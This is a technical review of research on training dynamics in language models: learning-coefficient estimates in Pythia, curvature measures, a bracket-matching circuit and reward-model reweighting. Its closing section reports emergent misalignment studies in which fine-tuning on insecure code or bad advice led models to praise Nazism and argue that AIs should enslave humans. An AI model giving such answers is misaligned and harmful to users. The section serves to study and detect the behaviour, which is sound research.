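Their quantization method limits the weights to a range and rounds them to a grid of evenly spaced values. With a range of −0.4 to 0.4 and a spacing of 0.1, a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.4. They searched for the range that did the least damage, then found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. An increase of 0.5 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 40% less probability. A model that needs a finer grid is harder to compress.

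As training went on, the models' LLC estimates rose and the models became harder to compress. For each model size, a linear fit between LLC estimates and compressibility had an R² of at least 0.98 over a range of checkpoints. Other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights gave less regular results.

| Method | Relation to the LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantization with the best range | Close to a straight line over selected checkpoints |
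| Quantization with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but a worse fit |
| Factorization (replacing a matrix with a product of thinner ones) | Mostly less compressible as the LLC rises, but flat late in training at 6.9 billion weights |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less tolerant of noise as the LLC rises |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern |
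| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Too irregular to compare |

The researchers suspect that the results for equal noise reflect changes in the size of the weights during training. The same could be true of the LLC estimates, because the sampler used to compute them also adds noise to the weights, although it rescales the noise for each weight.

The R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers left some checkpoints out of each fit and describe the fitted line inconsistently. In the introduction, they describe the LLC as linear in the number of bits, as the formula predicts, but in the results they describe it as linear in the number of grid intervals. It cannot be exactly linear in both, because the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of intervals.

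A bigger problem is that both quantities rise during training. When the researchers plotted compressibility against the training step instead of against the LLC, the curves looked much the same. Any quantity that rises steadily during training might fit about as well. A period when the LLC fell would be a stronger test, since compressibility should then improve, but the larger models had no such period.

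For all sizes above 70 million weights, the LLC rose smoothly, without the falls that helped Hoogland and colleagues divide the training of their three-million-weight model into stages. Large models may still develop in stages. Pythia's training processed about two million tokens per step, so the first checkpoint in the study comes after about four billion tokens, already within the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

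### What an estimate in the hundreds means

The LLC estimates for these models are in the hundreds. If the largest model were regular, its LLC would be about 3.45 billion. A singular model can have a much lower value, but Urdshals and colleagues themselves list these estimates as unrealistic.

The sampler's settings suggest why. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by nβ, which was 30. An estimate of 100 therefore means the sampled weights had a loss 3.3 nats higher than the checkpoint's on average, and 300 means 10 nats higher. A model that gave all of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. The sampler was therefore reaching networks that had lost much of their ability to predict text, far outside the neighbourhood of the checkpoint that the LLC describes.

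Ji and colleagues report the same difficulty. With the usual pull towards the trained weights, the sampler moves each weight by several times that weight's size. If the pull is strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the samples reflect little besides the pull.

The estimates change with the choice of nβ, although in theory multiplying by nβ should largely cancel its effect on the sampling. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, assuming that the distortion is similar throughout training. They also used different step sizes for different models, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.000003 for the largest, so the estimates are weak evidence of how the LLC depends on model size.

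Longer sampling would take a lot of GPU time. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, even with four chains of only 100 steps each.

### Samplers on networks with known answers

Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution assume that the slope of the loss does not grow too quickly as the weights move away from a minimum. Neural networks probably violate this assumption. If the loss is w⁴, for example, the slope is 4w³. With a step size of 0.1 and no noise, a sampler at w = 1 moves to 0.6, closer to the minimum at 0. From w = 3 it jumps to −7.8, and from there to about 182. With a smaller step, the sampler diverges only from points further out, but random noise can eventually carry it there.

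In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) therefore tested samplers by experiment on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices with no ReLU or similar function in between. Mathematicians have worked out the exact LLC for these networks. The largest network tested had about 100 million weights.

All five samplers tested gave the right answer on average at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant share of its runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which adapt the step size to each weight, were accurate over a wider range of settings. They were also better at ranking networks by their LLC. The ranking matters more than the exact value when researchers follow one model through training.

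Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to notice. If the step size is too large, it gives impossibly high values or none at all. In a small transformer, plain SGLD could instead give plausible but inaccurate estimates. Urdshals and colleagues used an RMSProp-type sampler, so their method was reasonable by this standard.

The benchmark cannot show that the method is accurate for Pythia. Errors depended on the geometry even within deep linear networks. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the points with the most freedom but accurate at more typical points, where the two adaptive samplers' estimates were too high. A transformer may have kinds of singularities that no deep linear network has. Researchers can also find the best step size for a linear network by comparing estimates with the true value, which they cannot do for a language model.

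Computing exact LLCs for ordinary language models is a very distant prospect. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first algorithm that always finds the exact LLC for a broad class of models with two weights. Surprisingly, adding layers to a network that reuses the same two weights can lower its LLC.

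### Removing noise from the estimates

The loss measurement is another source of error. Researchers usually compute the loss on a small batch of text, so two measurements at the same weights give different results. The standard estimate also subtracts the loss at the checkpoint. This baseline is questionable in the middle of training because the sampler may find lower losses nearby.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, starts from an existing alternative that needs no baseline. It uses the variance of the loss among the sampled weights:

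λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of the loss

If the loss is u², the sampled losses have a variance of 1/(2(nβ)²), and multiplying this by (nβ)² gives the correct LLC of 1/2. But differences between batches add to the variance, and the formula multiplies this noise too. Cai measures the loss on several independent batches at each sampled setting of the parameters, estimates how much of the variance comes from the batches, and subtracts it.

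In five training runs of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, while the corrected estimate reached a low point in mid-training and then rose again. A researcher looking for stages of training would have missed this rise without the correction.

The method corrects only the measurement of the loss, so the estimate is still wrong if the sampler visits the wrong weights. A slope in the loss at the checkpoint also adds to the variance, so during training the estimate reflects more than the LLC. Cai tested the method on toy models and the digit networks, not on language models.

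### A reward model with nine billion weights

Researchers can use an estimate to make a change and see whether it has the intended effect, without first settling whether the estimate is accurate. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues did this with susceptibilities, which earlier studies had measured in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They used a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The model was based on Google's Gemma 2 9B and learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

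Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers measured this with RM-Bench, a test in which the model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The right answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one on Easy questions, shorter or less formatted on Hard questions, and similar in style on Normal questions. The original model was right on 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

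Wang and colleagues sampled model weights near those of the trained model and estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the loss on each type of question. They then solved for weights on the training pairs that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights, and in those pairs they swapped the better and worse answers. They also tried a more detailed target that treated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question separately. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

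| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | All RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising right answers. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the susceptibilities contained more information than length.

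The simple target had a serious side effect. Some RM-Bench questions sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to answer them. On the Easy version of these questions, accuracy fell by 44 points. The researchers looked for training pairs that could explain the drop and found 2,112 in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. When the researchers reset their weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy fell by only 13 points and the improvement on Hard questions remained. The retraining was a good test of the explanation because it could easily have failed.

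The weights also raised Hard accuracy in models on which the researchers had taken no measurements, by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Being able to reuse the weights helps justify estimating the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. A rival method suppresses formatting features inside the model and needs no training. Its most comparable version gained 13.2 points on another reward model.

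The study is better evidence that the method is useful than that the theory behind it is right, because susceptibilities predict the effect of very small changes in the data and these changes were large. Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths and chose among them using the resulting benchmark scores, including scores on RewardBench 2, so neither benchmark is an independent test. Susceptibilities of this kind are closely related to influence functions, an older way of estimating how individual training examples affect a model. The study reports nothing about phase transitions or the components that produce the bias, since it targets losses on a benchmark.

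### Following activations through training

Other methods compare a model's activations at different checkpoints instead of sampling weights. In 2025, Xuyang Ge and colleagues did this for Pythia models using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a version of a sparse autoencoder that works on several checkpoints at once. It uses the same list of features for every checkpoint but gives each feature a separate direction at each one. If a feature's direction has almost no length at early checkpoints and then grows, the feature probably formed during that growth.

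Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. Ge and colleagues interpret this as a change from learning simple statistics of the text to learning features. They also estimated which features contributed to the models' performance on particular tasks, which links the changes inside the models to their behaviour.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) instead summarise the activations in two numbers. At a given layer, the vectors for a document's tokens form a cloud. The first number measures how far the cloud's centre is from the average of other documents, relative to the cloud's spread. The second is the effective number of directions in which the cloud spreads out. It is 4 if the vectors vary equally in four directions and not at all in others, and close to 1 if nearly all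 the variation is in one direction.

Plotting one number against the other at each layer gives a path for each document. In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered the same small region within the first few layers and stayed there. In 156 runs with random weights, most paths drifted away. Some ended where all the tokens in a document have nearly the same vector, and others ended where documents are hard to tell apart.

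Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer points inside the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. They call this a phase transition, meaning a change in the geometry of the activations, not in a Bayesian posterior. A share of points inside a boundary can jump even if the points move gradually, much as the share of perfect answers can. But a second measure, which has no such boundary, changed between the same two checkpoints. In untrained networks, a document's movement from one layer to the next partly continues its previous movement, and this tendency dropped to nearly zero. Pythia has no public checkpoints between these steps, so the change could have been abrupt or spread over the whole interval.

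| | Crosscoders | Phase diagram |
|---|---|---|
| What they follow | Individual features | Two numbers per document and layer |
| What they require | Training another network on activations from many checkpoints | Running each checkpoint once on a set of documents |
| What changes | Most features start to form around one point, complex ones later | Activations settle into one region between steps 256 and 512 |
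| What the change means | Researchers can examine the features that formed | Not tied to a particular skill or circuit |

The phase diagram requires much less compute than a crosscoder, but someone using it to monitor a training run would learn only that the activations had begun to resemble those of other trained models. A crosscoder can show which features appeared, if it matches them correctly across checkpoints.

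The change in Pythia-1.4B happened after about 0.5 to 1 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form later, at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their larger models, so the two transitions are probably different events. The change in Pythia-1.4B also came well before step 2,000, where Urdshals and colleagues began measuring the LLC, so their smooth curves cannot show whether the LLC changed at the same time.

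## Bracket matching in Pythia-1B: testing geometry against a known circuit

Comparing LLC estimates with compressibility tests the estimates for a whole model, but not for a single component. Wang and colleagues could compare each head's LLC with its role in their two-layer model because they knew the roles from ablations. Ji and colleagues were the first to make this comparison in a large pretrained model, Pythia-1B. They used interventions to find the components that match brackets, without looking at the geometry, then measured the geometry around every component and checked whether it agreed with the intervention results.

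They expected the two methods to agree because both measure how much the model's output depends on a component. If the model depends more on a component, removing that component's output should change the predictions more, and moving its weights should raise the loss faster.

### The task

The model reads strings of nested brackets of four types and has to predict the next closing bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". A simple procedure always gives the right answer. It adds each opening bracket to the top of a list, called a stack, and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes. The right prediction is the closing bracket that matches the one on top.

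Like the rules of Othello, this procedure gives an exact value for every hidden variable at every position. For example, after "( [ ]", the nesting depth is 1, and the unclosed bracket is round and two tokens back.

Pythia-1B was trained on general text and code, not on this task. At positions where the next token is a closing bracket, its top prediction is correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes are opening brackets, which the rules nearly always also allow. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86.0% of the time.

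### A circuit in five stages

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each of the 144 components. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to assign roles to 26 components.

| Stage | Components (layers counted from 0) | Role |
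|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | The MLPs in layers 1–5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read which type of bracket must close |
| 4 | The MLP in layer 11 | Convert the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | The MLPs in layers 13–15 | Shape the final prediction |

The most convincing test involves 24 directions in the residual stream that the researchers found to encode the stack's contents. For each of six places in the stack, one direction encodes whether the place is occupied and three encode the type of bracket. Removing these directions from the outputs of the stage 2 components cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the drop in accuracy depends on which directions are removed.

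Another test shows that the account is incomplete. When 24 components could write only along directions for the token, the stack, the position and the answer, the model kept 76.3% of its preference for the correct bracket. The model kept 90.3% when the directions were instead chosen only for carrying the most variance.

The circuit is also messier than the table shows. Removing the answer directions from any one of the last three MLPs raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points, so these MLPs partly work against the right answer. Some components' roles also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, ablating one layer 7 head hurt performance at step 1,000 but improved it at step 32,000.

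In the small transformers of Sharma and colleagues, blocking a single attention connection ruined performance. Pythia-1B distributes the computation more widely. Even the head in layer 14 that helps find the matching bracket attends most to that bracket in only 17.6% of cases, averaged over a range of distances. Removing this head's answer directions reduced accuracy by 8.2 points.

### Depth is decodable before training

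Ji and colleagues also trained linear probes on layer 2 at each checkpoint. On strings with two types of bracket, the probe for nesting depth already had an R² of 0.864 at random initialisation. The R² of the probe for the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket rose from 0.034 at initialisation to 0.558 by step 2,000, and ended at 0.684.

The difference probably comes from how depth and distance depend on the text. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, so their order doesn't matter. Random attention mixes earlier tokens, which preserves a rough count of each kind of bracket. Distance depends on which brackets are already matched, and a rough count does not contain that information.

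A successful depth probe on the finished model is therefore no evidence that training created the representation. The distance probe is much better evidence, though the contrast is weaker with four types of bracket. In that case, the distance probe's R² was 0.226 at initialisation, 0.637 at step 2,000 and 0.589 at the end of training.

Neither probe shows that the model uses the variable. Sharma and colleagues could decode depth from their small models but found it unnecessary, and they said nobody had tested whether this holds at larger scale. The stack experiment doesn't settle the question, because the 24 directions encode depth and bracket types together.

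### The usual sampler moves the weights too far

The small noise that SGLD adds at each step accumulates. With the settings that Ji and colleagues first used for a single head, 160 steps move each weight by about 0.063, more than twice the typical size of a weight. When they ran the sampler on the whole model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, almost as high as for uniform guessing.

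The software library's standard settings did not solve the problem. Depending on the step size, the weights moved by about three or seven times their typical size, and all 48 chains ended with the model's predictions damaged. The loss on the sampled text often fell below its starting value, because the sampler was in effect training the model on that text. Nearly all of these LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true LLC.

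The pull has to be about 7,000 times the library's setting to hold the weights in place, and a pull that strong leaves little but random noise around the checkpoint.

Ji and colleagues therefore drew random displacements directly and kept only those that preserved the predictions. They measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. A draw passed only if the average divergence was at most 0.02 nats, the loss changed by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. In a panel of 33 components, every draw passed for 88.5% of component-checkpoint pairs when the typical displacement was 10% of a weight's typical size.

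They also used this divergence as the loss. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum by definition, which removes a standard objection to measuring the LLC in the middle of training. But the geometry now describes how to preserve the model's current predictions, including its mistakes, rather than how to fit the data.

### Fisher trace, count and quartic correction

Close to the checkpoint, the loss rises roughly as a square. With suitable axes, moving a distance x along direction i raises it by ½μᵢx², where μᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The Fisher information matrix contains these curvatures. Ji and colleagues define the Fisher trace of a component as half their sum:

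A = ½ Σ μᵢ

A random displacement of typical size r raises the loss by r²A on average. The trace is large if a few directions are very steep or if many are moderately steep.

The LLC is supposed to count constrained directions regardless of how steep they are. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the usual estimator gives

q = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

where τ is the inverse temperature, previously written nβ. A direction adds almost ½ if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is far below.

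Suppose a component has curvature 100 in one direction and zero in all others, and τr² is 10. The trace is 50 and the count is about ½. Doubling the curvature raises the trace to 100 but leaves the count at about ½. Adding a second direction with curvature 100 instead also raises the trace to 100, but it raises the count to about 1.

The formula approximates a count of constrained directions only when τr² is large. When τr² is small, every term is close to τr²μᵢ, so the estimate is approximately the Fisher trace times a constant. At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated each component's LLC with τr² = 10, and the resulting ranking had a 0.997 correlation with the ranking by Fisher trace. At larger values the estimate does behave like a count, but it keeps growing, roughly as (τr²)^0.6 between 10⁴ and 10⁶. This is because the curvatures range continuously from large to tiny, with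 no natural cutoff between constrained and free directions.

The quartic correction measures how far the loss departs from a square. Displacements in opposite directions are equally likely, so odd powers of r cancel in the average, leaving

average loss = r²A + r⁴B

We can isolate B by measuring the loss at two distances, r and r/2. Halving the distance divides the Fisher term by 4 and the r⁴B term by 16, so subtracting four times the loss at r/2 from the loss at r cancels the Fisher term and leaves ¾r⁴B.

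This correction was tiny as long as the predictions were preserved, typically 0.03% of the estimate at τr² = 10⁴. In this region, the LLC estimate therefore adds almost nothing to the Fisher information. This result applies only to the estimate, because fourth-power directions count towards the true LLC but not the Fisher trace. At these temperatures, those directions may add almost nothing to the LLC estimate either.

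### Where geometry and ablation agreed

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs, so the agreement does not come only from the difference between heads and MLPs.

Ji and colleagues also ran a harder test, which checked whether the two measures change at the same time. They computed the Fisher trace, the count and the ablation effect for every component at all 154 checkpoints, then correlated their changes between consecutive checkpoints, adjusting for the model's loss, weight size and training step. They also measured the gain Fisher, which is how sharply the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. The table gives median correlations, and those for the count and the gain Fisher are also adjusted for the Fisher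 trace.

| Change in | Own ablation effect, all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 | Typical component's ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count (τr² = 10⁶) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace correlates with its own ablation effect (0.51) only slightly more strongly than with the median effect of all components, so most of that correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. Some of it is specific to the component, since replacing its ablation effect with that of a randomly chosen component lowers the correlation to 0.26. But the trace does little to distinguish the circuit from the rest of the model, because the correlation is almost as high for components outside the circuit.

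The count is more specific to each component, but it nearly fails for the components the researchers understand best. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by steepening directions that are already constrained. This raises the trace but not the count, as in the example with a doubled curvature.

The gain Fisher agrees almost perfectly with ablation. This is not very surprising, because ablation scales a component's output down to zero and the gain Fisher measures the effect of changing its scale slightly. The result mainly shows that small and complete ablations agree. The gain Fisher is still useful in practice because the researcher does not have to choose a replacement for the component's output.

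The trace also depends on the inputs a component receives and on how later layers use its output, so it can change even when the component itself has not. Ji and colleagues swapped groups of weights between checkpoints and attributed 44% of the changes in the trace to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and 21% to the component's own weights. Most components' traces rose late in training because their inputs changed. Changes to their own weights alone would have lowered the traces slightly.

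### Redundant heads

The eight heads in layer 0 compensate for one another when one is ablated. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 logits, while the reductions from ablating each head alone added up to 0.08.

A small formula shows how this can happen. Let two components with strengths a and b produce the output a + b − ab, and let both strengths be 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either strength alone drops to 0, but it falls to 0 if both do. Measuring the geometry of each component separately misses this joint effect too. Changing either strength while the other stays at 1 never affects the output, so each component looks completely free.

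The measurements on the layer 0 heads are consistent with this. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating them together. A survey that measures components one at a time, by geometry or by ablation, can therefore miss an important group.

The heads can be measured as a group, but this has not yet solved the problem. At the final checkpoint, the joint LLC estimate for the eight heads was 3.90, compared with 4.14 for the sum of their separate estimates. The theory predicts a joint value below the sum when components constrain the same directions. Between steps 32,000 and 143,000, the joint estimate more than doubled, while the effect of ablating all eight heads fell from 2.80 to 1.56. The two measurements used different strings and scores, so the comparison is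 not a strict test, but it provides no evidence that the joint estimate tracks the group's importance.

Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the network's response to another. Over training, this measure correlated weakly with the interaction between ablating the two components. The adjusted correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for control pairs, and the difference appeared on three independent sets of strings.

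### Natural text and the choice of units

The researchers repeated the comparison at the final checkpoint on brackets in natural text. The correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among attention heads it was −0.18. They had not identified a circuit for natural text, and the sample had only 177 closing brackets. Ablation ranked the components fairly similarly on both kinds of text, with a correlation of 0.67, so a completely different set of components is not a good explanation for the drop. Removing the stack directions also still cut accuracy on natural text, from 83.6% to 58.2%.

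The result also depends heavily on the units used for the displacements. In the main experiment, the random displacements were proportional to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When Ji and colleagues instead moved every weight by the same typical amount, the correlations were 0.86 on the bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. These displacements also differed in overall size from those in the main experiment, so the units may not explain the whole difference.

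The Fisher trace depends on the units of the weights, but the true LLC does not, because rescaling a weight cannot change how many directions the data constrain. A ranking that changes this much with the units is therefore a ranking by curvature, even if the researchers computed it with an LLC estimator.

### What this means for earlier LLC results

The study gives a reason to compare any LLC curve with a curve of ordinary curvature. Wang and colleagues had done this for their two-layer model, using the trace of the Hessian, which is closely related to the Fisher trace. The Hessian trace also separated the types of attention head and revealed some of the stages of training, but it correlated less reliably with the LLC in the stages when the induction circuit formed. The LLC estimate can therefore differ from curvature in small models, as it also did in Hoogland and colleagues' regression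 network. It is not yet clear whether the difference comes from real singularities or from the sampler moving far from the checkpoint.

Ji and colleagues show how a sampler that wanders too far from the checkpoint can produce a misleading curve. If sampling always ruins the network, the sampled loss stays nearly constant, so its gap from the checkpoint's loss grows simply because the model improves. In their SGLD runs on the whole model, the estimate had a correlation of about −0.99 with the model's loss. This explanation works best early in training. After step 2,000, a constant sampled loss accounted for only 18% of the variation in the estimates with two types of bracket and 49% with four.

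The same effect could have contributed to the steady rise in the LLC that Urdshals and colleagues found in Pythia, since their sampled weights also had losses several nats above the checkpoint's. But Ji and colleagues ran plain SGLD and did not test the Urdshals setup, which used an RMSProp-type sampler, a stronger pull toward the checkpoint and, for the larger models, fewer steps.

Using the same sampler settings at every checkpoint is necessary but may not be enough. Cullen and colleagues repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained network, changing only the sampler's settings, and the estimate shifted systematically with the strength of the pull. Even with fixed settings, the same amount of noise disturbs Pythia-1B's weights proportionally less at later checkpoints, because the weights grow during training.

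Estimates from a wandering sampler can still contain information. The estimates for single components rose with the R² of the distance probe (adjusted correlation 0.46), while none of the local measures did. However, changes in the estimates between neighbouring checkpoints were almost uncorrelated with changes in the probe's R² (0.02), so the estimates followed the slow trend but could not show when the representation was forming.

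### One model and one task

Ji and colleagues list their main limitations as one model, one synthetic task, one main set of inputs and one choice of units. A second set of strings gave nearly the same results, so the findings don't depend on the particular strings sampled. But both sets came from the same generator, and the model came from a single training run. Without a second training run, nobody can tell whether the trend shared by the components is typical of language models or specific to this one.

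The choice of task also limits what the study can show about phase transitions. Pythia-1B learns to match brackets gradually and only partly, so there was no sudden change in this skill to detect from the geometry. Ji and colleagues also used interventions to decide which components mattered before examining their geometry. Someone monitoring a new model would instead have to start from a change in the geometry and find the unknown mechanism behind it.

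## Emergent misalignment: a transition during fine-tuning

Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small new dataset, can produce a faster change that matters directly for safety. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that it didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some praised Nazi ideology, and others argued that AIs should enslave humans. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

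Fine-tuning on the same code did not cause similar misalignment when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching, so flawed code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the intent the examples imply. The test format also matters. Some fine-tuned models seemed unaffected until the researchers asked for answers in a Python template, which resembled the training data.

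### One added direction

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that still shows the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of insecure code. Larger models generally gave more misaligned answers, except in the Gemma family. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

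Turner and colleagues also reduced the fine-tuning itself to very few weights. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to some of its weight matrices. The smallest possible adapter has rank 1. It adds two trainable vectors, a and b, to a single matrix W:

output = Wx + s·(a·x)·b

Here s is a fixed scale. The number a·x measures how far the input points along a, and the adapter adds b multiplied by this number and by s. The adapter can therefore only move the output forwards or backwards along b, whatever the input. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, it has 10,000 numbers to train instead of 25 million. Training an adapter this small was still enough to produce emergent misalignment.

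Because so little changes, researchers can follow b through the whole run and measure how sharply its path turns. At step t, they take the displacements from the current vector to the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between these displacements is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it doubles back. For example, if b moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the displacements from the middle point are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

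Turner and colleagues found that the direction rotated abruptly during a short part of training. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the trained weights, also spiked clearly. The rotation coincided with the change in the model's answers, so they described a phase transition in both mechanism and behaviour.

### An attempt to repeat the result

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They then trained the model on good advice, and then on bad advice again. The rank-1 adapter's path turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no correlation between this turn and the misalignment scores. In later phases the path had many peaks and troughs, whether the advice was good or bad. The gradient norm's only clear spike was near step 200, and they consider it spurious.

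This is weaker evidence against the original result than it seems. Their gradient curve and the misalignment scores they compare with the rotation come from runs with a much larger adapter, of rank 32 and attached to many matrices. Their results make the rotation doubtful as a general marker of misalignment, but do not properly test whether it lines up with behaviour within a single run.

Rao and colleagues also found that 40 examples of good advice seemed at first to reverse the model's misalignment and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice misaligned the model again.

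### When the behaviour changes

In these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. All-or-nothing scoring like this can make a gradual change look abrupt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that applying different judges or thresholds to the same answers substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment.

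Betley and colleagues therefore also tracked a continuous measure, the log-probability that a model gives to misaligned choices. They fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on either secure or insecure code. The log-probabilities of the two groups began to diverge after about 40 steps, rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code and levelling off or falling in the others. This measure makes the onset fairly easy to date, but it does not jump there.

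The models' coding behaviour had begun to diverge before step 40 and kept changing afterwards. Betley and colleagues conclude that stopping early would not separate the skill from the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) concludes the opposite. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. The two studies used different models and differ over how much task performance has to remain.

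False statements may be an early sign of malicious answers, but not a reliable one. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of a Qwen model with seven billion weights, found that when the model trained on bad medical data, false statements became common 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did. When it trained on bad mathematics data, false statements also increased, but malicious answers did not follow.

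### Order parameters for behaviour

Researchers can also look for a transition in a model's answers without deciding beforehand which behaviour to measure. Physicists usually describe a phase transition by an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases, such as the density of water, which jumps at the boiling point. Choosing a good one takes insight. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, avoid this choice by comparing everything the model writes before and after each point in training. Let p(x) be the average probability of an answer x over a few checkpoints before the point, and q(x) the average over a few checkpoints after it. One of their measures of the difference can be written as

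D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

D is 0 if the answers before and after are indistinguishable, and 1 if one can always tell them apart. A peak in D marks a transition in behaviour. When Arnold and colleagues applied the method to the pretraining of Pythia models, D peaked at different times for different prompts.

A peak shows when the answers changed but not how. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (August 2025), Arnold and Lörch applied this approach to emergent misalignment and added order parameters written in plain English. A language model judges each answer for a property such as alignment or verbosity, and they measure how much the distribution of these judgements changes. Sorting answers into categories discards information, so this change cannot exceed the change in the distribution of the full answers. Dividing the first change by the second gives the share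 of the transition that the property captures.

Suppose D is 0.5 for the full text. If the share of misaligned answers rises from 0 to 20%, D for alignment is 0.11, or 22% of the total. If the share of long answers rises from 10% to 60% at the same point, D for length is 0.27, or 55% of the total. The model's answers then changed more in length than in alignment, and someone tracking only misalignment would miss this. These percentages of the total can overlap, since the long answers may also be the misaligned ones, so they need not add up to 100%.

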